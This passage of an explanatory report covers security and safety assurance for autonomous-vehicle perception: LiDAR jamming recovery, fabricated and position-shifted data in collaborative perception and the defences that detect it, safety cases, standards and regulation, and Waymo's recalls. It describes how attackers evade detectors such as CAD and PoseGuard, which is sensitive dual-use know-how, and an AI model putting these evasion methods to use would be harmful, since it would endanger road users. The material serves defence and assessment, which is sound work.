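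The 1,780 clean test examples produced no false alarms. If the examples are independent, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 0.17 per cent, which is still about two false alarms a minute at the simulator's 20 frames a second. The examples also all come from a single simulated route.

The attackers in the experiment did not know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This may be true of the acoustic and electromagnetic attacks, but it does not apply to the digital one. The researchers leave tests of adaptive attacks and tests on real vehicles to future work.

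### Recovering LiDAR data under jamming

Detecting an attack does not restore the lost data. In a jamming attack, the attacker floods the LiDAR with laser pulses, which makes its distance measurements almost random. A vehicle that only rejects this data cannot use its LiDAR until the attack ends.

In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) try to recover the true distances during a jamming attack. A LiDAR unit records how the returning light varies over time, but normally keeps only the strongest peak. The weaker, genuine reflection may still be in the full recording. Many modern units measure in several directions at once. The attacker's pulses look the same in all the recordings, while genuine reflections arrive at different times because the objects are at different distances. A neural network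 called PULSAR-Net uses these differences to mark and remove the attacker's pulses, and the strongest remaining peak gives the distance.

The team trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it with a real jammer and a LiDAR unit developed with a major supplier. The network recovered 92 per cent of the vehicles hidden by the attack in static scenes and 73 per cent in driving scenes. The table shows mAP for CenterPoint, the best of the three detectors tested.

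| Scenes | No attack | Jammed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 67.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Driving | Not measured | 0.2 | 63.1 |

This is a large improvement, but more than a quarter of the hidden vehicles in the driving scenes stayed hidden. The test included only three such scenes, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h, and the annotations covered only vehicles. A pedestrian reflects fewer laser pulses and could be harder to recover. The recovered data might be good enough to stop the car safely, but the test does not show that the car could safely keep driving.

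PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second on a powerful desktop graphics card. Yoshida and colleagues suggest running it only when a separate detector finds jamming. A false alarm from that detector would then matter less than one that triggers braking, provided that PULSAR-Net does not damage clean data. Developers should test whether it does. The simulated attacks used in training varied the pulse timing, but the physical test reproduced an existing attack that was not designed to defeat PULSAR-Net.

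### False data from other vehicles

In collaborative perception, connected vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. An attacker who controls one vehicle can send false data with a valid digital signature, so checking the sender's identity does not detect the false data.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called CAD, in which every vehicle shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. Each vehicle checks for places that are free on one map and occupied on another, then merges the maps and compares the result with the detected objects. A fake car in an area that an honest vehicle's map marks as free triggers an alarm.

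CAD's headline result is a 91.5 per cent detection rate with a false-alarm rate below 3 per cent, although results for individual attacks on simulated scenes range from 81 to 84 per cent. The check takes 92 milliseconds, nearly a full LiDAR cycle. The false-alarm rate was higher for pedestrians, at about 14 per cent. Detection also fell when frames arrived late. With half of the frames delayed by 100 milliseconds, CAD detected about 60 per cent of false objects with its timing correction and 35 per cent without it.

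The CAD team tested attackers who falsified their own maps to avoid contradictions, but a later adaptive attack was much more effective. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, used the shared maps to choose places that honest vehicles could not see well. CAD's success rate against fake objects fell from 83.5 to 32.0 per cent, but recovered to 63.2 per cent when the fake object stayed for three more frames. Even against the older attack, three other defences stopped only 12 to 18 per cent of fake objects.

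An attacker can also slightly shift the reported position of a real vehicle instead of inventing one. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted a nearby vehicle's reported position by at most half a metre per frame. The false and true positions overlap so much that CAD rarely detects a contradiction, but over several frames the tracker may register a lane change. In simulation, the attack caused needless braking on nine of 12 clear roads and cut the car's speed by an average of 52 per cent within a second. In four of ten other runs, it delayed braking for a real obstacle.

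Their defence, PoseGuard, first selects the objects that could change the car's plan. It then compares the shared result with what the car's own sensors detect and, if the two disagree, compares the data from each vehicle around that object. This last comparison takes less than 5 milliseconds. The table gives detection rates at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so a check that raised alarms at random would have a detection rate of 5 per cent.

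| Check | Attack | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | Shifts of up to 0.5 metres, simulated data | 5–13% |
| PoseGuard | Shifts of up to 0.5 metres, simulated data | 58–84% |
| PoseGuard | Shifts of up to 0.5 metres, real recordings | 49–53% |
| PoseGuard | Weaker signal, shifts of 0.5–2 metres, simulated data | 9–15% |

PoseGuard works much better than CAD here, but the last row shows how an attacker could adapt. PoseGuard mainly detects the unusually strong signal an attacker uses to outweigh honest vehicles. Without that extra strength, the attack still moved the object as intended in 42 to 68 per cent of single-frame tests, compared with 75 to 94 per cent for the full attack. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard might accept the lower success rate to avoid detection.

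Shared data is most useful where a car's own sensors lack a clear view, and the car could ignore it elsewhere. If another vehicle reports a pedestrian behind a parked van and no third vehicle can see the spot, the car cannot tell whether the report is true, but it can slow from 50 to 30 km/h. This cuts its stopping distance on dry asphalt from 27 to 13 metres. If the report is false, the gap to a following driver who reacts within a second shrinks by less than 6 metres.

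## How test results support approval for the road

Developers and authorities increasingly use a safety case to decide whether a vehicle's test results are good enough for public roads. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, the evidence for each claim, and the assumptions that link the two. In the running example, the detector found all 12 pedestrians who stepped out at night. This evidence could support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the detector misses no more than 22 per cent of such pedestrians, but only if the 12 scenes are independent and resemble the ones the vehicle will encounter. An assessor who doubts either assumption can reject the claim even if they accept every test result.

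### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the developers want to start a trial in their five cities, by day and night, with a safety driver in each car. They make a separate claim for each kind of failure, because a good result for one can't make up for a bad result for another. Pedestrians the detector never reports count as late detections.

| | Rare scenes | Poisoned training data | False sensor input |
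|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector is late for fewer than 5% of pedestrians who step out at night | If one supplier poisons 20 drives, reviewers notice before release | If an attacker fools one sensor, the car still avoids the pedestrian |
| Evidence | 59 independent night scenes, all passed | Ten controlled poisoning tests with different triggers, all noticed | 20 track approaches per attack, no collisions |
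| Main assumption | Staged scenes are as hard as real ones | A real trigger is no harder to notice than the planted ones | The attacker cannot fool two sensors at once |
| Result that blocks release | One late detection | One planted attack that reviewers miss, or unexplained missing boxes in the real data | One collision, or too much needless hard braking on clean drives |

The rare-scene entry currently blocks the trial because the developers have 12 of the 59 scenes they need. They can record or stage 47 more, or remove night driving from the operational design domain so that they no longer need the claim.

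The 5 per cent limit would be far too loose for a driverless service. If a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 miles at night, the limit allows one late detection every 20,000 miles. Showing that the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 scenes without a late detection. Even the trial depends on the safety driver watching the road, and in Tempe the driver was looking at a phone.

The evidence about attacks is weaker still. Reviewers who notice all ten planted attacks could still miss 26 per cent of similar ones, and 20 approaches without a collision could still occur with a collision rate of 14 per cent. Both figures apply only to the attacks the testers chose, so any report of these two claims should always include the threat model.

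Before running the tests, the developers should write down which results would block approval. Otherwise, they can too easily dismiss a single failed scene afterwards as unrepresentative.

### Four voluntary standards

Four standards cover most of this ground. Carmakers are generally free to ignore them, although customers and authorities may ask for them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera's software fails to recognise a pedestrian in the dark. It does not cover attacks. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers reduce the risk from the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets criteria they set themselves.

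ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components in vehicles. A PAS is a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. This one covers datasets from their requirements to their maintenance after release, and developers have to argue that the data suits the intended use.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, deals with safety cases more directly than the other standards do. It lists many topics that a safety case must address, including the separation of training and test data. It requires independent assessment but sets no pass marks.

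Under ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard from 2021, developers list what an attacker might target, work out the possible routes, rate how feasible and harmful each attack would be, and decide how to respond. The standard addresses vehicle electronics in general, so developers have to add training data to the list themselves.

The gap between AI safety and cybersecurity was already known in 2021. That year, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and its Joint Research Centre, recommended testing models and data for poisoning and false input throughout their life. It also recommended that security policies cover suppliers and bought-in pre-trained models. The report described the evidence on such attacks as limited to theory and controlled experiments. That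 description is out of date, because researchers have since attacked commercial cars and a vehicle moving at 60 km/h, but the advice holds up well.

### Binding rules in late 2026

UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, and in the EU it has covered all new cars since July 2024. Carmakers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, including risks from suppliers, and must assess and test each vehicle type. The regulation's original list of threats includes false messages to the vehicle but not poisoned training data. Approval authorities also check each other's work. Under guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, an authority must share its cybersecurity information at least 14 days before granting a first approval.

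In June 2026, the forum adopted two sets of UN rules for automated driving, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country, including the United States and China, can adopt or ignore. Under both, a manufacturer must show with a safety case that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Authorities audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, and the system must include cybersecurity measures.

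The binding document, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), member countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The guidance on interpreting the rules was still a draft as of GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), with more work due in September. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, called the rules a beginning, not the "definitive validation" of the technology.

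The EU has had its own binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, so it doesn't have to wait for a UN regulation. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, combine tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The EU can adopt a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to its own rules, according to the European Commission (2025).

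The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving as of May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the country's regulator, NHTSA, began collecting comments in July on new voluntary guidance, which may cover topics such as safety cases and roadworks. The comment period runs until July 2027.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Data | Rare scenes | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Some guidance on machine learning | Search for unknown hazards | Excluded |
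| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, preliminary | Detailed duties for datasets | Data must cover the intended conditions | Mostly left to other standards |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Argue that data is suitable and separate | Argue about rare and unforeseen events | Security plan |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Nothing specific to training data | Not covered | Threat analysis and testing |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding where applied | Supplier risks in general | Not covered | Certified management system, testing |
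| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Evidence open to audit | Foreseeable scenarios | Cybersecurity measures |
| EU rules for automated vehicles | Binding | Manufacturer's documentation | Relevant scenarios | Cybersecurity under type approval |

Nearly all of these are requirements to follow a process and justify the result. None sets a maximum miss rate for a pedestrian detector or a maximum success rate for an attack.

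### How far the EU AI Act reaches

As written, the EU's AI Act comes closest to a law against poisoned training data. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be robust and, where appropriate, to have measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 10 adds duties on data quality.

But neither article applies directly to AI that is part of a type-approved car. Article 2 exempts products covered by a list of older safety laws, including the EU's vehicle approval rules, from most of the Act. The Act amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. Future type-approval rules could therefore require protection against poisoning, with the Commission deciding how strict the requirement is.

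AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic is a separate high-risk category, and the exemption for vehicles does not apply to it. The same pedestrian detector could therefore fall under Article 15 in a roadside traffic-control system but not in a car.

### Fixed thresholds or the manufacturer's own argument

The UN rules deliberately omit pass marks. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. Under proposed guidance, also on GlobalAutoRegs, no single approach to assessing safety is presumed better than another.

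Supporters of this approach argue that a fixed number cannot suit every system. A robotaxi in one mapped city and a motorway pilot face different dangers and use different sensors. Publishing tests also encourages developers to tune their models to the test scenes, and attack tests go out of date quickly. The detectors that Wang, He and colleagues retrained would have passed a legal test based on the older attack pattern, but a newer method could still fool them.

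A public threshold stops the manufacturer from choosing the claim, the evidence and the limit all by itself. It lets outsiders compare products, and an authority with few machine-learning experts can apply it. US law tends to favor this approach. Sidley notes that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, while the UN draft contains requirements such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so a vague standard would leave the regulator with little to enforce.

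The 2022 EU rules mention an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, and allow manufacturers to use other measures. Showing from driving data alone that a system meets this figure, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years. The figure can serve as a target for the safety case, but the manufacturer has to argue that the system meets it using more than driving data.

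Public thresholds are therefore better suited to narrow claims, such as how early a system must report a pedestrian who steps out at night. An authority could publish the limit and the scoring rules but keep its test scenes secret and replace them regularly. It could also require every manufacturer to state the number of independent scenes behind each claim. Manufacturers could still make their own arguments, but these would be easier to compare.

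### What to test again after a change

A safety case describes one version of a system in one operational design domain. Changes weaken it in different places.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | How often dangerous scenes occur, bench results for the sensor alone | All scene tests that can block release, poisoning checks on the new data, attack tests on the new model |
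| New sensor | The hazard list, how often dangerous scenes occur | Scene tests with new recordings, attack tests at every level, cross-check thresholds |
| New city | Attack tests, if the model and sensors stay the same | Scene frequencies, tests on local streets and signs, false alarms in local weather |

Retraining needs the most discipline because it happens often and the changes can seem harmless. New data that improves detection in fog may make the model worse at night, and a printed pattern that caused no errors in the old model may cause them in the new one.

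Waymo's trouble with school buses illustrates the risk of software updates. The company's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses. The recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. The fix may not have worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

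Developers have to consider more than the streets when they assess a new city. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal to extend a passage on safety cases in the UN guidance. The original passage mentioned new behaviours and traffic flows, and the proposal adds traffic density and new types of moving object. A city with many electric scooters could differ on the last point even if its roads look familiar.

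### How field data corrects the estimate

Once the vehicles are in service, the developers can check the assumptions against what happens on the road. Suppose their safety case for a driverless service assumed that a pedestrian steps out once every 1,000 miles at night, and claimed that the detector detects at most 1 in 1,000 of these pedestrians late. Together, these imply at most one late detection per million miles at night. After 2 million miles at night, the fleet has recorded 5,000 step-outs and nine late detections.

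| | Safety case | Field data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-outs per 1,000 miles | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Share detected late | 0.1% | 0.18% | 1.8 |
| Late detections per million miles | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

If the original estimate were right, a fleet would record nine or more late detections in 2 million miles only about 0.02 per cent of the time. So the estimate was wrong, and more of the error came from the assumed frequency than from the detector. Retraining the detector would therefore not be enough, and the developers might also have the cars slow down beside parked vehicles or avoid the busiest streets at night.

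They can decide in advance how many late detections should suspend the service. If the limit is six in the first 2 million miles, a fleet that exactly meets the claim has a 1.7 per cent chance of being suspended needlessly, while a fleet with the true rate in the table has an 88 per cent chance of reaching the limit. A single event should be enough to suspend the service if it injures someone or has an obvious cause that could recur.

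Field data can also leave out pedestrians whom the car never detected. If the cars flag only half of their late detections, a count of 9 means the true number is 18, so reviewers need to check a random sample of ordinary driving as well as the flagged events.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and the next day another had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

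Waymo thought it had dealt with the problem in June. Its July recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists six entries into construction zones in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV's spokesperson cited these restrictions and corrections when explaining the November order.

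The July report says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so perception was not necessarily the cause. If the priorities were wrong, the planner may have driven between the cones even though the perception model had detected every one. The June update changed both the recognition of construction zones and the priorities, and made cars slow down in possible construction zones. It came with better handling of planned closures and more remote assistance. Testing the perception model alone could not have shown whether this combination worked.

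*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall lists eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. These incidents show that the June update had not solved the problem. They don't show whether it helped, because that depends on how many closures the cars passed before and after the update. The number of cars is also a poor measure of the number of independent failures. The seven cars that drove between cones on 18 May were in the same region and may all have made the same mistake for the same reason.

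The remedy for all 4,488 vehicles is to keep them off freeways while Waymo works on a permanent fix. This restriction narrows the operational design domain and works whether the fault lies in perception, planning or information about closures.

California will lift its restriction when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but the DMV's public statement gives no numerical standard for this. To be 95 per cent confident that the cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 100 closures, the department would need to see them handle 299 independent closures without a mistake. Waymo could run this test with safety drivers or on closed roads. Its overall record, which by its own account includes 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, cannot replace such a test. The DMV acted because construction workers were present in the zones the cars had entered, although none of the closed-lane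 incidents in the new recall caused a collision or an injury.
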